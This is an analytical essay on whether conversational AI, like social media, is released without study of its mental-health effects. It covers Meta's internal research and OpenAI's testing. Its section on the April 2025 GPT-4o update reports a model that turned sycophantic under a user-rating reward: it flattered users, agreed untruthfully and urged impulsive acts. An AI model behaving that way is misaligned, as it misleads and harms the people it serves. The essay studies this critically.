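# Social Media's Untested Mental Health Effects and the Release of Conversational AI

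## The argument from social media to conversational AI

Conversational AI is software that holds open-ended conversations with people, by text or voice. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible reply to almost anything a person writes. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released to the public on 30 November 2022, made such software a mass product. Psychologists, technologists and legislators soon began to compare it with social media, which, they say, reached most adolescents before anyone outside the companies had studied its effects on their mental health. They fear that companies are again releasing a product without first studying those effects.

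Companies sell conversational AI in two forms. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, does many jobs, from writing code to explaining homework. A companion bot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is sold as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The AI developer and former teacher Mandy McLean writes in *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We’re Giving It Our Hearts* that companion apps differ from general assistants in their design, because they express affection and adapt to a user's emotional cues over time. In practice the two forms overlap, and ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI all offer companion features, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight*. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, therefore define a companion by what it does for the user, regardless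 of what its designer intended. By their definition, Claude is a companion to a person who confides in it every night, but a rule that covered only products sold as companions would not cover that person.

### How fast conversational AI spread

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September. A month later, Google's parent, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares this growth with that of social media by counting the months from each product's launch.

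| Product | Launch | Months to a billion users | Users counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | September 2023 | 20 | monthly |
| Gemini (first called Bard) | March 2023 | about 41 | monthly |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | about 44 | weekly |
| TikTok (international app) | September 2017 | 49 | monthly |
| Instagram | October 2010 | 92 | monthly |
| Facebook | February 2004 | 103 | monthly |

These figures are rough. Weekly counting is the stricter method, so ChatGPT's lead over the social apps is a little larger than the table suggests. But OpenAI's count of a billion included users of its programming tool Codex, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), citing a footnote in a usage study by OpenAI's own researchers, also notes that one person with several accounts or browsers can be counted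 more than once. Meta AI and Gemini are built into apps and phones that billions of people already had. The analytics firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated that in May 2026 ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users and Gemini had 662 million, when Google was announcing 900 million for Gemini.

ChatGPT reached a billion users in less than half the time that Facebook or Instagram took. The difference between ChatGPT and TikTok is slight, and for about two and a half years TikTok had more users than ChatGPT did at the same age. Speed matters to the argument because it determines how long researchers have to study a product before it is widely used. A five-year study of teenagers could have begun when Facebook opened and reported results well before Facebook had a billion users, but ChatGPT reached that number too quickly for such a study.

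The figures for companion bots are smaller and older. Knox and colleagues report millions of active users each for Character.AI, Replika and the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, citing sources dated 2021 to 2024. The figures in the billions are for general assistants, while much of the alarm concerns companion bots. Anyone who combines the scale of assistants with the danger of companion bots has to show that people use assistants as companions often enough to matter.

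### The argument in five premises

US politicians were comparing AI to social media soon after ChatGPT's release. *To Move Forward with AI*, by Carlton and Neikrie (2023), two campaigners for social media reform, recounts a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023 at which members of both parties agreed that Congress must not repeat the mistakes it had made with social media. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, lists five attributes through which, in their view, social media did damage and which AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. It includes mental health as one of several harms, alongside misinformation and political division. *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, by Sanders and Schneier (2025), returns to the comparison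 and asks whether AI will end up controlling its users too.

The version of the argument that deals most directly with mental health comes from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch, who publish the newsletter After Babel. *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, published there, calls chatbots the next "uncontrolled mass experiment" on children and proposes that society presume that technologies that radically alter childhood are "harmful until demonstrated to be safe". By December 2025, about 1,200 people, including dozens of leading figures in psychiatry, had signed an open letter printed in Psychiatric Times (2025). According to the letter, AI companions exploit attachment, the bond through which children develop, whereas social media exploited attention.

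Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Companies released social media to adolescents without testing its psychological effects.
2. Social media harmed some of those adolescents.
3. Tests before release would have shown the harm and changed what the companies released.
4. Companies are releasing conversational AI in the same way.
5. Conversational AI resembles social media in the respects that caused harm, or has harms of its own.

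Conclusion: companies or regulators should assess the psychological effects of conversational AI before its release.

Premises 1 and 4 are factual claims about what companies did and do. Dated records showing which studies existed at launch, what they measured and who read them would support these claims. The absence of any public record of such studies is weak support, because companies keep much of their research private. The phrase "in the same way" also needs care, because a company can test extensively whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice without ever measuring whether a month of conversation leaves people lonelier.

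Premise 2 is also a factual claim, but it is about cause and effect, and researchers still dispute it. It also needs a standard of comparison. Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed if they are worse off overall than they would be without the product, or than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. These two comparisons can lead to different conclusions, because a companion bot might leave a lonely person better off than no bot would, but worse off than a bot that encouraged them to call a friend.

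Premise 3 is probably the hardest to support because it is counterfactual, and no record can show what would have happened. The best available support would be to show that a test feasible at the time could have detected the harm, and to give a reason to think that somebody would have acted on the result. Both are open to doubt. Facebook opened in 2004 to students at Harvard only, whereas Haidt and Rausch date the damage to the early 2010s, when adolescents began to carry social media on smartphones. A test at launch would have examined an earlier product on older people. Haidt and Rausch also write that "we had no way of knowing" about delayed effects on children's development, and a short test would have missed such effects. But a pilot among 13-year-olds might well have detected quicker harms, such as lost sleep or sexual approaches from strangers.

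After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026) argues that the companies learned from their own research that they were harming young users, and carried on. If that is right, a test that a company ran and kept private would have changed little. For the premise to hold in that case, someone outside the company must be able to see the results and delay the release.

Premise 5 joins two claims with "or", so only one needs to be true. The claim that chatbots resemble social media needs evidence about which features of social media caused the harm and whether chatbots share them. Haidt and Rausch point to engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, as measured by the company. They say both industries make money by maximising it. The claim that chatbots cause separate harms needs direct evidence on chatbots, and the open letter on attachment relies mostly on this claim.

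The conclusion also contains a "should", but none of the five premises does. The argument needs the further premise that assessment would prevent enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks, including keeping a helpful product from people in the meantime. Haidt and Rausch supply this premise with their presumption of harm. They also favor acting early because social media is now so enmeshed in children's lives that parents and legislators find it very hard to remove.

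This argument fails if one of its premises is false, but its conclusion could still be true. If social media turned out to have harmed almost nobody, premise 2 would be false and the comparison would no longer support the conclusion. But if studies of chatbots showed that some users came to depend on them and withdrew from other people, that would be reason enough to assess the next chatbot before its release. Drug regulators require trials of a new medicine whether or not the previous one did harm. Premise 3 would be false if no test in 2004 could have foreseen the smartphone, but the conclusion could still be true because researchers now know more about what to measure.

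Some of the best-known doubters are in roughly this position. Karen Mansfield, Andrew Przybylski and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute fear a repeat of bad research as much as of bad products. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers advocate for comprehensive framework to study AI's impact*, they object that people often treat social media as an isolated cause of poor mental health in the young, and so overlook how differently young people use it and in what circumstances. They want studies of AI that can establish causes and that do not assume AI is a problem, which puts them at odds with a presumption of harm. Yet Przybylski also wants a framework that holds technology companies accountable "in a proactive, incremental, and informative way". This goes only part of the way towards demanding assessment before release, and it does not depend on social media having been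 harmful.

### The research terms

Most of the dispute over premises 2 and 5 is about whether an association is causal. Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to a companion bot for two hours a day are lonelier than people who never do. The bot may have made them lonely, they may have sought it out because they were already lonely, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may have led to both. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defends social media by granting that heavy users are more depressed but denying that this shows why.

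A randomised trial deals with the problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. If a coin toss decides which half of 1,000 volunteers gets the bot for a month, each half will have about the same number of lonely people, and a clear difference at the end is very likely due to the bot. This reasoning applies only to what was assigned by chance. McLean cites a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults in which heavier chatbot use went with greater loneliness. But the participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so that finding is an association.

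Trials have other limits. For ethical reasons, researchers do not assign some children to start using social media at 10 and others to wait until 16. A trial that changes the habits of scattered individuals also cannot show what happens when a whole school changes at once.

When researchers cannot run a trial, they look for a natural experiment, a comparison that relies on an accident of timing or location instead of random assignment. High-speed internet made social media more appealing because photos and videos loaded quickly, and it reached some regions a year or two before others. Researchers can compare the mental health of young people in the early and late regions. But broadband also brought online games and streamed films, so the comparison does not isolate social media. Natural experiments are even harder to find for conversational AI, because the faster a product spreads, the fewer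 places remain without it to serve as the comparison.

Researchers commonly give the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. On a loneliness scale with an average of 50 and an SD of 10, the effect is 0.2 SD if the people who got the bot average 52. The typical bot user is then lonelier than about 58 percent of the comparison group, instead of 50 percent. Even this small shift in the average can increase the share of severely lonely people, those scoring above 70, by more than half. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone shifts by the same amount, that share rises from 2.3 to 3.6 percent.

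An average can also hide harm. If the bot raised loneliness by 10 points in 2 percent of users and did nothing to the rest, the average effect would be 0.02 SD. A trial would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

Haidt and Rausch distinguish two questions. The product-safety question is whether a product harms some of the people who use it. The population-harm question is whether it measurably worsens the mental health of a whole population. A product can be very dangerous without measurably changing national statistics, most simply because few people use it. If 1 percent of a country's teenagers used a companion bot and it made one in ten of those users depressed, that would be one teenager in a thousand, too few to stand out in a national survey. Harm from a widely used product can also escape notice if it is rare. Based on OpenAI's count of 1.2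 billion weekly users, a harm affecting one user in 10,000 would affect 120,000 people.

Haidt and Rausch find social media harmful on both questions. They reason that when most adolescents use a product and more than a fifth of its users report a given harm, the population as a whole must be harmed. The Oxford researchers' complaint about single causes applies mainly to this step from users to the population, because many things besides social media can affect a nation's mental health. Premise 2 claims that social media harmed some adolescents, so it depends only on the product-safety question. It could be true even if national statistics were flat, and a national rise in depression would not be enough to prove it.

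## What each industry measured before release

Premises 1 and 4 both depend on what counts as testing. A company may launch a product knowing nothing about its users' mental health, or knowing a good deal that it keeps private. Critics call the product untested in both cases, although the remedy is research in the first and disclosure in the second.

### Five meanings of "untested"

Five cases are worth separating.

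1. The company measured nothing about its users before release.
2. The company measured only engagement.
3. Someone studied the product's effects on users, but only after release.
4. The company studied the effects and did not publish what it found.
5. The company studied the effects before release and used the results in its decision.

A release is untested if the company did not first study the product's effects on users' mental health, so only the last case clearly falls outside the term. The cases can overlap. A company can launch a product with only engagement data, study its effects ten years later and keep the results private, as Meta roughly did.

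The list doesn't include a developer that tests its chatbot's replies for problems such as encouragement of self-harm but never studies its users. This is better than measuring only engagement, but not as good as the fifth case.

### Facebook's first decade

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other universities over the following months. It admitted high-school students in September 2005 and anyone aged 13 or over a year later. There is no public record that anyone studied its effects on users' mental health before any of these steps. Few people would have expected a study at the launch, when Facebook was a 19-year-old student's project. The later steps are harder to excuse, because by then Facebook was a company with investors and was recruiting minors.

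As Facebook grew, it learned to compare versions of its product with A/B tests. The company shows each version to a different random group of users and keeps whichever does better on a chosen measure. The measure was often engagement. Six school districts are suing Meta (Facebook's parent company, renamed in 2021), TikTok, Snap and Google. Their brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), quotes Meta's internal documents at length. According to one document, users spent 40 percent more time in the app each day after Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one ranked by an algorithm. In others, the company set targets of a 5 percent increase in time spent in the first half of 2014 and, for Instagram, a rise from 40 minutes per daily user in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

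The brief gives only the districts' side, and their lawyers chose the quotations. But in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a judge who heard both sides similarly found that Meta built features to maximise engagement and time spent, particularly among teenagers. The evidence included a May 2020 slide with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent".

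An A/B test is a randomised trial, so Facebook already had the best available tool for finding out how its product affected people. It could have added a short questionnaire on mood or sleep to any of these tests. One experiment came close to this, and the reaction to it probably made similar experiments less likely.

### The emotional contagion experiment

Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, published the experiment in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. They tested whether emotions spread between friends through the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open Facebook. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users. It withheld some friends' posts containing positive words from one group, and some containing negative words from another. Each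 such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance, depending on the user, of being left out when that user looked at the feed. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. The pattern reversed for people who saw fewer negative posts. The experiment is weak evidence about mental health, because the largest effect was only 0.02 standard deviations and the words in a post are an indirect measure of mood, since people may match the tone of what they have just read. It is stronger evidence of what Facebook could measure, because the company detected in a week an effect far too small for an ordinary university study to detect.

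The paper caused an outcry over consent. It said that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Critics replied that nobody reads such a policy as an agreement to take part in an experiment, and journalists found that Facebook had added the word "research" to it only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Cornell's ethics board had not reviewed the study, reasoning that Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal's editor published an expression of concern but did not retract the paper.

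Some people, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, defended Facebook. They pointed out that the company was free to change everybody's feed without studying the effects, and that punishing it for publishing would discourage it from publishing again. I think later events have partly supported their view, because much of what outsiders know about Meta's later research on well-being came from a leak or a lawsuit.

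### What Meta learned about its users

Meta's staff were studying harm directly by 2017, thirteen years after Facebook launched. That summer a data science intern surveyed 1,300 users, built a model from the answers and circulated a note titled "Have we made people addicted to Facebook?" The districts' brief describes several of the larger studies that followed.

In 2018 researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and matched their answers to records of their activity on the site over the previous month. They classified 3.1 percent as having severe "problematic use" and 55 percent as having mild problematic use. A year later they revised the questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and found problematic use in 12.5 percent. To count, a person had to report two things "very often" or "all the time": a loss of control or guilt over using Facebook, and damage to their sleep,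 parenting, relationships or productivity. Meta published the 3.1 percent figure and described it as an upper bound. Readers of the published paper would not have known that the mild cases existed. The 12.5 percent figure does not refute the 3.1 percent figure, because it came from different questions and a different population.

Instagram's research on teenagers is better known, because the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked part of it in 2021. In a survey of 2,503 users aged 13 to 17, one in five said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Based on a separate survey of 22,410 users, staff wrote that "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". After Babel adds that 20 percent of the girls in that survey said Instagram made these issues better.

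These are teenagers' own judgments about what caused their feelings, and the surveys had no comparison group. Meta stressed such limits when it released annotated versions of the leaked slides, which infuriated some of its researchers. One conceded, "I understand why they have to defend against the causal claim externally", but asked why the company found it so hard to take responsibility for bad experiences that it could have limited. I think the surveys do not establish how much harm Instagram caused, but they gave Meta ample reason to run a study that could measure it.

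### Project Mercury

Meta designed such a study in late 2019 and called it Project Mercury. According to the brief, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen planned to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a second group used them as usual. The researchers would combine surveys with activity logs from the two apps and usage data from people's phones. They considered the design "of much higher quality" than the published research.

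In a pilot, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to slides dated September 2020. Meta then ended the project, saying that bad press about the company had biased the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, asked whether bad press could really explain the whole effect. A researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee feared that if the results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had hidden what it knew about cigarettes.

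Meta disputes this account. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the method flawed. According to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), Stone said the pilot tested whether the design could overcome expectation effects, meaning changes that come from what people believe about a treatment. He said Meta stopped because the design could not, and that the pilot showed only that people who already thought Facebook harmful felt better without it.

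In a drug trial, a dummy pill keeps patients from knowing who got the medicine, but people in the pilot knew whether they had quit Facebook. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because someone who thinks Facebook is harmful may feel better after quitting simply because they expected to. The pilot therefore measured the effect of a week off Facebook together with the effect of expecting it to help, and the effect of the week off alone could be much smaller.

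Stone went further and said that the result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform". If so, the pilot gave Meta no reassurance either. The company could have compared people who thought Facebook was harmful with people who did not, or relied more on outcomes less affected by belief, such as whether someone's phone was in use at three in the morning. It could also have published the pilot and explained its flaws. The passages in the brief don't include the number of participants or the size of the effect, so outsiders cannot judge how large an effect a better study would probably have found.

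In December 2020 the US Senate asked Facebook whether it could determine if greater use among teenage girls was associated with more signs of depression. Facebook answered "No." The districts call this a lie. The pilot's result, as they quote it, is about "people" rather than teenage girls, so the answer may have been literally true, though it was uninformative.

### What Meta did with its findings

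Meta continued its research after the leak. According to internal slides cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, Meta estimated by August 2022 that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4 percent used it at hours when it was probably displacing sleep. In 2023, Meta began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. Most of this work fits both the third and fourth cases because Meta studied the effects long after release and did not publish the results.

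Social media offers a partial example of the fifth case. In Project Daisy, Facebook and Instagram tried hiding the number of likes on posts to ease teenagers' stress about it. In 2021 Instagram settled on letting users choose whether to hide the counts, so a concern about well-being did change the product, though only as an option. The Shorenstein Center at Harvard examined the project in a review of the leaked documents.

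A former employee, Volichenko, described in court in August 2026 a case with a worse outcome. Instagram had a reminder for teenagers to take a break, and staff considered switching it on by default. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports that managers feared a large drop in the company's core metrics, which they would have had to explain to their own superiors. The reminder stayed off unless a teenager turned it on, and almost none did. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had written publicly that more than 90 percent of the teenagers who set the reminder kept it. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer and whistleblower, testified that month that the company's culture made it "practically impossible" to deliver such features, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Both were witnesses against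 Meta, so their testimony needs the same caution as the brief.

### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview" and said it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. The announcement listed known weaknesses, such as confident wrong answers and wordiness. Effects on users' mental health were not on the list, and nobody was yet studying them.

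OpenAI has since explained that personal advice was not a primary focus at the time and that people came to use ChatGPT for it much more over the following years. That is believable, but this use was not hard to foresee, since people had confided in ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, and Replika had been selling companionship since 2017. OpenAI first studied emotional effects in depth in 2025, in work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a randomised trial, and published the results. ChatGPT therefore fits the third case.

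### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when this was untruthful or against their interests. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives an unusually detailed account of how an AI company decides on a release.

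The update combined several changes to how the model learned, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good on its own. The combined model went through four kinds of checks before release.

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests covered mainly malicious use, along with the model's answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide.
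- Staff who specialise in model behavior talked to the model at length. Some said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.
- An A/B test put the model in front of a small number of real users. OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they used it, and they seemed to like it.

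None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes the user, but their work was not yet part of the release process. When a few experts had vague misgivings about an update that users liked, OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back, and chose to release it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended. Late that night it changed the standing instructions included in every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

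This release does not fit neatly into any of the five cases. OpenAI had measured far more than engagement, but none of its checks measured how people fared after using the model. The A/B test was misleading because people tend to like flattery, so their approval counted in favor of the fault OpenAI needed to find. A longer test with the same measures might have produced even more favorable results.

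The episode is also mixed evidence for premise 3. A feasible test would very probably have caught the problem, since OpenAI built one soon afterwards. But the company also received a faint warning before release and overrode it because the numbers were good. OpenAI has since promised to treat faults of personality and behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results are favorable.

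### Companion bots and chatbots inside social apps

Much less is public about the products that cause the most alarm. Neither Character.AI nor Replika is known to have studied its users' mental health before launch. As with Facebook's early years, the absence of known studies is only weak evidence that none were done. Later studies of Replika's users came largely from outside researchers.

Snapchat's My AI shows how far research can lag behind a launch. Snap added the chatbot to its app in February 2023 and made it free for every user in April. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) cites figures showing that 72 percent of British adolescents who were online had tried it by June. The paper's own survey of 303 Belgian secondary-school pupils, conducted that August and September, found that about 70 percent had used My AI. Users rated how often they felt various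 emotions after chatting with it, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and averaged 2.0 for positive emotions and 1.6 for negative ones.

Those mild reactions give little support to the idea that My AI distressed the typical teenager. But a single survey of how pupils feel after a chat cannot detect a slow change in their friendships, and this one was published more than two years after the free release. Snap's risk assessment before launch was about data protection, and Britain's Information Commissioner provisionally found it inadequate in October 2023, particularly on the risks to children.

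Meta put chatbots into apps that already had hundreds of millions of young users, after its own researchers had spent years documenting problematic use. It has published no pre-release study of the chatbots' psychological effects. In the New Mexico trial, an expert on child exploitation testified that adults and adolescents could draw the chatbots into sexualised conversations. Testers can look for this kind of failure before launch by posing as children themselves, without recruiting any.

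### Psychological tests in system cards

AI companies usually publish a system card with a major model, a document that describes the model and the tests they ran on it. The early cards dealt mostly with dangerous information, bias and prohibited content. In October 2025, after OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* introduced two sets of test conversations, one for mental health and one for emotional reliance. A model fails the emotional reliance test if its replies encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT in ways that OpenAI's policies forbid. A second language model grades the replies. OpenAI said at the time that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

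In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's updated model behaved as the company wanted 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the version released that August, according to the news report *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. OpenAI had picked hard cases, so the result does not mean that most ordinary conversations went wrong in August. But the August version was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released it before this test was in place. This is some of the best evidence for the first half of premise 3, at least for chatbots, because a test that was feasible at the time would have exposed a large fault.

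Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored better than its predecessors in evaluations covering self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. Anthropic has also published results on Claude's sycophancy and its responses to people who mention suicide.

I would take these scores seriously, with two reservations. First, OpenAI writes the policy, chooses the conversations and supplies the model that grades the replies, so a high score means that the chatbot behaves as OpenAI thinks it should. Second, the tests assess only individual replies. If a man talks to ChatGPT for three hours every evening and gradually stops seeing his friends, each reply might be kind, sensible and within policy, and might even include a suggestion that he call someone, so the model would pass even though he was worse off.

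Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The revised card warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This warning applies at least as strongly to mental health, because the setting there includes the user's whole life.

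### Would a trial in 2004 have helped?

Premise 3 is much harder to defend for social media. If Harvard had insisted in 2004 on a proper trial of Facebook before letting students use it, could that trial have revealed how the product would affect 13-year-olds with smartphones in 2014?

The trial would have been difficult even with the students. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, it would have needed about 1,600 people in each of two groups, or roughly half of Harvard's undergraduates in total. It would also have had to assign whole colleges instead of individuals, because a social network is useless to someone whose friends are not on it and may affect people who never join. Facebook opened to one college after another, so it could easily have chosen the order at random. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin later treated the staggered opening as a natural experiment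 and found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, so a large trial in 2004 might well have detected an effect.

A 2004 study of Facebook would have covered college students using a website on a computer. Facebook added the News Feed in 2006 and the like button in 2009, and the ranked feed, Instagram and the smartphone also came later. A favorable result would have been misleading if the company had still been citing it ten years later. An unfavorable result would have given some reason to worry about younger users, but no way to estimate how much.

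Premise 3 is more plausible if it refers to a series of tests, one before each major change in the product or in who could use it. Two such changes were the admission of high-school students in 2005 and the introduction of the ranked feed. By 2012 Facebook could run a trial on almost 700,000 people in a week. It could have introduced a change at a random set of schools, asked the pupils about their sleep and mood for three months, and only then released it more widely. Like any short trial, this would miss slow harms, as well as any that appear only when nearly everyone of the same age has a phone.

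Judging by their record, the companies might not have acted on better evidence. Meta dropped Project Mercury after a bad result and left the break reminder off because it feared the effect on its metrics. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its own experts' doubts. Project Daisy is a counterexample, but a weaker one. A company that runs the test, interprets the result and stands to lose by acting on it has an obvious reason to find fault with the method.

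Repeated testing would matter even more for chatbots, because they change faster. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. A trial of ChatGPT in November 2022 would have been out of date within months.

### How the two records compare

The launches of Facebook in 2004 and ChatGPT in 2022 are comparable. As far as outsiders can tell, neither company studied its product's effects on users' mental health before release, so premises 1 and 4 are true of both launches. Both companies later refined their products through randomized comparisons on real users and judged the results by what people did or liked.

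The two records differ most in timing and openness. Meta's staff were surveying users about addiction thirteen years after Facebook opened, and most of their work became public against the company's wishes. OpenAI published a trial of emotional effects within two and a half years of ChatGPT's launch and added emotional reliance to its standard tests within three years. It withdrew a bad update in days and publicly explained what it had missed. It is therefore too strong to say that OpenAI has acted "in the same way" since 2025, though the phrase may still be accurate for companion bots.

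Meta, however, did more to measure how its products affected users. It asked tens of thousands of people how its products made them feel, and began an experiment to test whether people would be better off without those products. OpenAI now publishes tests of its new models, but they measure how often a model gives a forbidden reply, not whether its users are lonelier a month later.

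## Whether social media harmed adolescents

Haidt and Rausch (2026) make the fullest case for premise 2 in *Social media is harming adolescents*. They present it as a civil trial, in which the jury decides what is probably true, and defend this standard by comparing the consequences of the two possible mistakes. They argue that if society wrongly concluded that social media was unsafe, teenagers would have to wait until about 16 for an account, whereas if it wrongly concluded that social media was safe, millions would suffer avoidable abuse and mental illness.

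They offer seven lines of evidence. Three are testimony, from young people, the adults around them, and company documents. The other four are kinds of academic study: surveys taken at one time, studies that follow the same people for years, experiments in which people cut down their social media use, and natural experiments. Most of the scientific dispute is about these four and whether heavy use causes depression and anxiety.

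### Direct harm and testimony

Some harms can usually be traced to social media with little statistical analysis, because they happen through the app itself. In Arturo Béjar's internal survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users, 13 percent of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous week. In 2022 Snap was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion (threats to publish a victim's sexual images), and an employee thought these were a small fraction of the abuse. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer direct harms of this kind every year.

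Their totals are less reliable. They apply Béjar's 13 percent to 39 million American adolescents and get 5.7 million victims a week, but the product is 5.1 million. The rate also comes from Instagram users aged 13 to 15, while the 39 million are aged 10 to 19 and use any platform. Even a tenth of the corrected figure would still be about half a million adolescents a week.

Young people's own judgments are mixed. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 25 percent of American girls and 14 percent of boys said social media harmed their mental health, and half the girls said it hurt their sleep. But 74 percent of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. When Haidt and Rausch surveyed Americans aged 18 to 27 with the Harris Poll, 47 percent wished TikTok had never existed, compared with 15 percent for YouTube. Among parents, 44 percent called social media the most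 negative influence on teenagers' mental health.

Reports from teenagers and their parents, like Meta's own surveys, have no comparison group, and both teenagers and parents have probably read the same alarming headlines. A girl's testimony is better evidence of lost sleep, which she can observe herself, than of what caused her depression.

### A doubled risk and 0.4 percent

Researchers have mostly relied on cross-sectional studies, which survey people once. *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Kelly et al., 2019) examined 10,904 14-year-olds from the UK Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children born around the end of 2000. Those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. Haidt and Rausch calculate that the risk for girls was 2.65 times as high, similar to the increase among girls who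 slept less than seven hours.

The same year, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published an analysis of 355,358 British and American adolescents, including the same cohort, and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Orben describes the work in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis. These surveys contain so many questions about technology and well-being that a researcher can combine them in a huge number of ways and pick, even unconsciously, the combination that gives a striking result. Orben counted 603,979,752 defensible analyses of the British cohort alone. She ran 20,004 of them, along with thousands on the American surveys, and reported the range and median of the results. Adolescents who used more technology tended to have slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being between adolescents. She judged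 this probably too small to justify a change in policy.

Both results can hold in the same data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 adolescents are heavy users, and 10 percent of the heavy users are depressed, compared with 5 percent of the others.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

Heavy users have twice the risk. The correlation is (10 × 855 − 90 × 45) / √(100 × 900 × 55 × 945) = 0.066. Its square, the share of variation explained, is about 0.4 percent.

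The share is tiny because heavy social media use is a poor predictor of depression. Ninety of the 100 heavy users are not depressed, and 45 of the 55 depressed adolescents are not heavy users. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the 2019 study, the researchers said that knowing a teenager's hours on devices would not help them much to predict the teenager's well-being. But a poor predictor can still be a substantial cause. If heavy use caused the extra risk in this example, it would account for 5 of the 55 cases, and the same rate among 39 million adolescents would be 195,000 cases.

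The example does not fully reconcile the two papers. Heavy use was more common in the real cohort, at about a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys, so a doubled risk would explain more of the variation in depression than it does in the example. If a fifth of adolescents were heavy users, and 20 percent of them were depressed compared with 10 percent of the rest, heavy use would explain about 1.5 percent of the variation.

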